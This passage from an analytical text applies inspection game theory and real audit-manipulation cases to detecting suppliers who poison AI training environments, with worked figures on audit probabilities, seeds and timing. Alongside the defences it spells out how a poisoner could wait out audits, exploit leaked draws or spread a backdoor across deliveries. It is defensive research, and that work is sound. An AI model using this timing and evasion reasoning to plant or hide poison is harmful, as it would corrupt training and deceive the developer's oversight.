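Checking dice rolls requires the least technical knowledge. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) reports that 20 ten-sided dice determined the digits of the seed at the audit's public meeting. Under the state's rule, randomly chosen members of the public roll the dice, or staff do if nobody attends. In practice, people may have to rely on video. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2024) provided a video link for the March 2024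 meeting and assigned the rolling to staff. A developer could invite its suppliers or an outside reviewer to watch.

The seed also has to be long. A two-digit seed would allow only 100 samples, and a poisoner who knew the manifest's order in advance could compute all of them. With 50 audits among 1,000 environments, about six environments would appear in none of the samples and about 31 in only one. Poisoning 20 of these, including the six that appear in none, would reduce the detection probability from 64% to at most 14%. A 20-digit seed has 100 billion billion possible values, far too many to search this way.

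### How a draw leaks

A draw can leak through ordinary office work as well as through theft. The table lists some likely routes for a developer.

| Leak | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Auditors ask a supplier for documents about particular environments | Require the same documents for every environment on delivery |
| The supplier's server records which environments auditors open | Copy the whole batch and run the audits offline |
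| Staff pass on the list | Generate the seed only after fixing the batch |
| People choose "at random" themselves and avoid neighbouring or tedious environments | Let the program choose and allow no substitutions |

Live data can be as useful as a list. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, Texas gave a company air quality readings every five minutes, and a news organisation reported an allegation that the company used them to adjust its emissions near a monitor. Oklahoma had given one of the company's facilities similar access but withdrew it after receiving such an allegation. A supplier that could watch an audit in progress would have the same advantage if it could still change its environments.

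The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects a selection of accounting firms' audits. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes how senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained the regulator's confidential lists of inspection targets and had colleagues revise the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams.

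According to economia's *KPMG director banned for life*, one of the regulator's employees took confidential data with her when she left to join KPMG, and another, who had been passed over for promotion, supplied the 2016 list. Better secrecy might have stopped the leaks, but the list was valuable mainly because KPMG could still change its papers. If the regulator had held fixed copies of every audit file before it chose its targets, KPMG would have gained much less from knowing the targets.

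Sometimes the people running an audit don't want it to find anything. The Vindicator's *Election workers found guilty of rigging recount in 2004* explains that, during a recount of the 2004 presidential election, Ohio law required each county to count a random 3% of its ballots by hand and by machine. If the counts agreed, the county could recount the rest by machine. Prosecutors said that two election workers in Cuyahoga County had secretly chosen ballots they knew would match, to avoid a long and expensive hand count. The prosecutor did not claim that this affected the election's result.

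A jury convicted both workers. They later pleaded no contest in a deal that gave them probation without an admission of wrongdoing, according to a press report reposted by Copswiki. An audit team under pressure to approve a batch before training starts could have a similar motive to choose easy environments. With a seed rolled in public, an observer could repeat the draw and compare it with the environments the team read.

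## Audits of repeated deliveries

Most suppliers deliver more than once, and a supplier can notice which deliveries the developer audited, perhaps because an auditor asked a question or reported a bug. If the developer has a fixed number of audits for the year, the supplier knows that one fewer remains after each audit it notices. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. Their results are theorems, but applying them to training environments is an inference, and the payoffs below are invented.

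### Dresher's game

Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation published the basic model in 1962. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, one use he had in mind was verifying a nuclear test ban. The game lasts n periods, and the inspector can inspect in m of them. The inspectee commits at most one violation. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect while the inspectee decides whether to violate. The inspectee sees every inspection, so it always knows how many remain. The inspector discovers a violation only by inspecting in the same period, and the game then ends.

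Here a period is one delivery, and an inspection is an audit of that delivery. We first assume that an audit always finds any poison. If the inspectee behaves honestly throughout, both sides get 0. If a violation succeeds, the inspectee gets 1 and the inspector gets −1. If the inspector catches the violation, the inspectee gets −b and the inspector gets b, where b is the penalty factor.

The solution given by von Stengel uses the quantity

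s(n, m) = Σᵢ C(n, i) × b^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to m,

where n and m are the periods and inspections still left and C(n, i) is again the number of ways to choose i things from n. As long as m is above zero and below n, the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

and the value of the game, meaning the inspector's average payoff when both sides play well, is

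v = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m).

With four deliveries, one audit and b = 1, we have s(4, 1) = 1 + 4 = 5 and s(3, 0) = 1, so the developer audits the first delivery with probability 1/5.

| Deliveries left | Audit probability if the developer still has its audit | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | −3/5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

These probabilities make the poisoner indifferent between attacking and waiting. Poisoning the first delivery yields 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5 on average. If the poisoner waits, the developer uses its audit with probability 1/5, after which an attack is safe and worth 1. Otherwise, three deliveries remain and the game is worth 1/2 to the poisoner. Waiting therefore also yields 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 = 3/5.

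Over the whole game, the audit falls on each of the first three deliveries with probability 1/5 and on the last with probability 2/5. Giving every delivery a 1/4 chance is a mistake if the supplier is counting.

| Timing of the single audit | Poisoner's best payoff if it can't see audits | Poisoner's best payoff if it counts them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all four deliveries | 0.50 | 0.75 |
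| Dresher's game | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the audit is equally likely to fall on any delivery, a poisoner who keeps count can wait for the audit and attack afterwards, staying honest if it hasn't happened before the last delivery. This succeeds three times in four without any risk. The higher chance of an audit on the last delivery makes waiting less attractive.

In equilibrium, the poisoner also randomises. For b = 1, it attacks with the same probabilities of 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 while the audit remains, and always attacks once the audit has been used. Overall, it succeeds 72% of the time, gets caught 12% of the time and stays honest 16% of the time.

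Avenhaus and Krieger extend the game to inspectors who sometimes miss a violation. If the probability d that an audit identifies a violation is above 1/(1 + b), the same formulas hold with b replaced by bd − (1 − d). In the example, lowering d from 1 to 0.8 raises the first audit probability from 20% to about 22% and the poisoner's payoff from 0.60 to 0.65. If d is below 1/(1 + b), an attack is profitable even when an audit is certain, so the poisoner always attacks at some point. The developer should then audit each delivery with probability m/n, using the current values of m and n. This probability depends on neither the payoffs nor d. For a large delivery that the developer only samples, d is the detection probability for the whole batch.

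### When the poisoner plans several attacks

Dresher solved the game for one violation and for as many violations as possible. Von Stengel solved it for any number in between and found that the inspector should use the same probabilities however many violations the violator plans. With four deliveries, one audit and b = 1, the developer should audit the first delivery with probability 1/5. The game's value to the developer is −3/5 if the supplier plans one attack, −1 if it plans two and −6/5 if it plans three.

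Suppose the supplier plans two attacks, each worth 1. If it poisons the first delivery, it succeeds with probability 4/5 and moves on to a game worth 1/2; otherwise it loses 1. Its average payoff is 4/5 × (1 + 1/2) − 1/5 = 1. If it waits, it has a 1/5 chance of two safe attacks later and a 4/5 chance of a game worth 3/4, which also averages 1. The audit probability of 1/5 therefore still leaves the supplier indifferent between attacking now and waiting.

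The developer therefore doesn't need to know about attacks it has already missed. After an unaudited first delivery, it should audit the second with probability 1/4, whether the supplier has one attack left or two. If the supplier's only attack has already succeeded, the developer can't change the outcome, so it can act as though the attack were still to come. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason why the number of planned attacks doesn't matter, but found no better explanation than the algebra.

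The attacks can differ in value. Von Stengel's example is a thief who steals nuclear material in stages and gains most from the theft that completes a bomb. Similarly, a backdoor might need poison in several deliveries before it works. The poisoner's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.4 if the backdoor needs two of the four deliveries, and to 0.2 if it needs three. These figures assume that a poisoner caught before the final attack loses only the chance to finish.

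The result requires the penalty for each attack to be proportional to what that attack would have gained. Von Stengel proves that otherwise the best inspection probability depends on how many violations have already succeeded. This is a problem for a developer that responds to finding an attack by checking everything the supplier has delivered, because the check could also remove earlier poison. A supplier with two successful attacks therefore has more to lose than one with none.

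Dresher's probabilities are still safe in that case, because a heavier penalty can only reduce the poisoner's payoff. But they may no longer be the best, and the developer can't calculate better ones by assuming it knows the past. Michael Maschler asked von Stengel in 1991 whether a solution for a fully informed inspector could help in such cases, and the 2016 paper leaves the question open.

### When the audits run out

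If the number of audits is fixed, a supplier can poison deliveries safely once the audits are used up. In the example, a supplier that waits for the audit has a 60% chance of making a later delivery that nobody will check. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to its probabilities, the inspectee acts legally while any inspections remain and violates as soon as they run out.

The developer can instead audit each delivery independently with the same probability p. A poisoner then can't use past audits to predict the next one, and poisoning any delivery has an expected payoff of 1 − (1 + b)p. The next table compares the two methods for four deliveries, a perfect auditor and b = 1.

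| Average number of audits | Poisoner's payoff with a fixed number | Poisoner's payoff with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0, because it stays honest |

Auditing each delivery independently with probability p deters the poisoner once p exceeds 1/(1 + b), the same threshold as in the basic game. A fixed number of audits deters the poisoner completely only if it covers every delivery. Even with three audits for four deliveries, the poisoner can wait to see whether the developer uses them all on the first three and, if so, poison the fourth.

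The difference is larger when the poisoner has more to lose. With b = 4, as in the basic game, one fixed audit in four deliveries still gives the poisoner an expected payoff of 0.375. With independent draws at 25%, an attack would have an expected payoff of −0.25, so the poisoner would stay honest.

Avenhaus and Krieger compare a fixed number of inspections with a random number that has the same average, and find that the violator's payoff is the same in both cases. They prove this for three steps and conjecture that it holds for longer games. They also reject an argument they have heard from practitioners, that a violator could wait for the last inspection and then act.

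Their comparison assumes that the violator has to act, like a smuggler who must cross a strait on one of several nights. Waiting is then risky because the last inspection may come on the last night. A poisoner who can stay honest avoids that risk, so the fixed number does worse in the table. A poisoner with nothing to lose (b = 0) gains nothing from counting, since its payoff is the same under both methods. Independent draws therefore help mainly against suppliers that the developer could deter.

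Hiding past audits from suppliers would also remove the weakness of a fixed number of audits. If the supplier couldn't tell when the developer had used an audit, giving each delivery an equal chance of being audited would leave the supplier with the same payoffs as independent draws. But this protection fails as soon as someone tells the supplier about past audits, whereas independent draws work even if every past audit is public.

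### Budgeting for a variable workload

The drawback of independent draws is that the number of audits varies. A developer that audits each of a supplier's 12 monthly deliveries with probability 25% will do three audits a year on average, but has a 3% chance of doing none and a 5% chance of doing six or more. A manager who sees no audits by late in the year might mistake this for a failure of the method and order an extra one. If suppliers came to expect this, the schedule would become predictable again.

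The variation matters less when the developer buys from many suppliers. If 40 suppliers each deliver once a month and the developer selects each delivery for audit with probability 25%, it needs ten audits in an average month.

| Audits the developer can carry out each month | Chance that the draw requires more | Actual audit probability if the developer drops the excess at random |
|---|---|---|
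| 10 | 42% | 22.3% |
| 15 | 3% | 24.9% |

A budget based on the average is therefore too small. If deterrence required a 25% audit probability, a developer that could carry out only ten audits would fall short even though its announced rule had not changed. Yim (2009), in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, studied how large a budget an auditor must commit to reach a target audit probability.

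The developer can avoid the variation if all 40 deliveries arrive before it draws the sample, by locking the 40 batches and drawing exactly ten, with a new draw every month. Each supplier then faces a 25% chance of audit each month and learns nothing about the next draw from the last. Fixing the number of audits is harmless here because nobody can change a delivery after seeing part of the draw. The weakness returns if the developer audits deliveries one at a time as they arrive, because suppliers that share information could work out how many of the month's ten audits remain.

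### Poison that stays in use

So far, each delivery has had only one chance of an audit. But a developer may keep using an environment for months and audit its whole collection repeatedly. A fault that stays in place then goes undetected only if every audit misses it.

In the example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an inspector who checks 8 of 20 controls with d = 0.8 has a 32% chance of finding a given faulty one. Over three independent cycles, the chance rises to 1 − 0.68³ = 68.6%. The cycles are independent only if the inspector draws a new random sample each time and missing the fault once does not make a second miss more likely. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails, and when the inspector avoids repeats until every control has been checked.

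| How the cycles are related | One cycle | Three cycles | Ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 32% | 68.6% | 97.9% |
| New samples, but inspectors either always or never recognise the fault | 32% | 62.7% | 79.5% |
| The same eight controls every time | 32% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| No repeats until the inspector has checked all 20 | 32% | 83.2% | 99.8% |

The second row cannot exceed 80%, the same limit as for an auditor who overlooks one trick throughout a batch. This row may be the more realistic case for environments, since auditors are likely to use the same checklist every month. A second team with different tools could help more than another audit cycle by the first team.

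The figures in the third row assume that the fault is equally likely to be in any control. They would all be zero against a poisoner who knew the eight controls.

Avoiding repeat audits works best if the environments can't change. Otherwise, a supplier that noticed an audit could poison the environment afterwards, knowing that the auditors wouldn't return for some time. The developer can prevent this by training only on copies it has frozen and by treating every update as a new environment.

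Repeated audits are of little use against poison that the developer trains on only once. Suppose one environment in a collection of 1,000 is poisoned, and the developer audits 50 a month with d = 0.8. If the environment stays in use, the developer has a 39% chance of finding the poison within a year. If the developer trains on it only in the first month, the chance of finding the poison in time is 4%, because the other 11 audits take place after that training.

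### When finding the poison late is worth less

Early and late detections count equally toward the detection probability. Avenhaus and Krieger describe two kinds of game in which timing matters. In a *playing for time* game, the violator tries to maximize the time between the start of the violation and its detection, and the inspector tries to minimize it. In a *critical time* game, the inspector succeeds only by detecting the violation before a deadline. For nuclear material, the deadline is based on how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's figures for this time range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium.

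The two approaches can rank the same audit schedules differently. Suppose a developer can audit 50 of its 1,000 environments every month or 150 every quarter, again with d = 0.8. A poisoner who can choose when to act will poison one environment right after an audit.

| | 50 audits every month | 150 audits every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection at each audit | 4% | 12% |
| Average time to detection | 25 months | 25 months |
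| Chance of detection within two months | 7.8% | 0% |
| Chance of detection within three months | 11.5% | 12% |

A developer that cares only about the average delay has no reason to prefer either schedule. But if a developer will train on the environment in two months, the quarterly audits are useless against this poisoner.

In their earlier *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger suggest two ways to use a playing for time model. An inspectorate can calculate the expected detection time from its number of inspections and its chance of missing a violation. Or it can choose an acceptable detection time and work out what would achieve it, such as a few careful inspections or more inspections that are less reliable. A developer could plan this way too, but a critical time model probably suits poison better, because the damage jumps when training starts.

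The next table extends the basic game, where the developer loses 120 if poison goes undetected, an audit costs 1 and d is 0.8. The loss of 20 for an early find also comes from that game, but the other two losses are new assumptions.

| When the audit finds the poison | Developer's loss from the poison | Loss avoided | Chance of poison that justifies an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 100 | 1.25% |
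| After training, before release | 70 | 50 | 2.5% |
| After release | 110 | 10 | 12.5% |

An audit after release is worthwhile only if the developer is ten times as suspicious as it would need to be before training. The loss after training is high because removing the environment doesn't remove what the model has learned from it, and the experiments described earlier suggest that further clean training may not either.

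The simplest remedy is for the developer to finish auditing each delivery before training on it, though this delays the use of new environments. A developer that can't wait could save a copy of the model before training on each new delivery. If an audit then found poison, the developer could return to that copy and lose only the training done since.

Audits after training can still deter a supplier. Suppose the poisoner keeps its gain G = 1 once training has finished, but loses L = 4 if a later audit identifies the poison. Poisoning stops being profitable when the audit probability reaches G/(dL), or about 31%, compared with 25% for audits before training. This works only if the poisoner expects that it can still be penalized when the audit happens.
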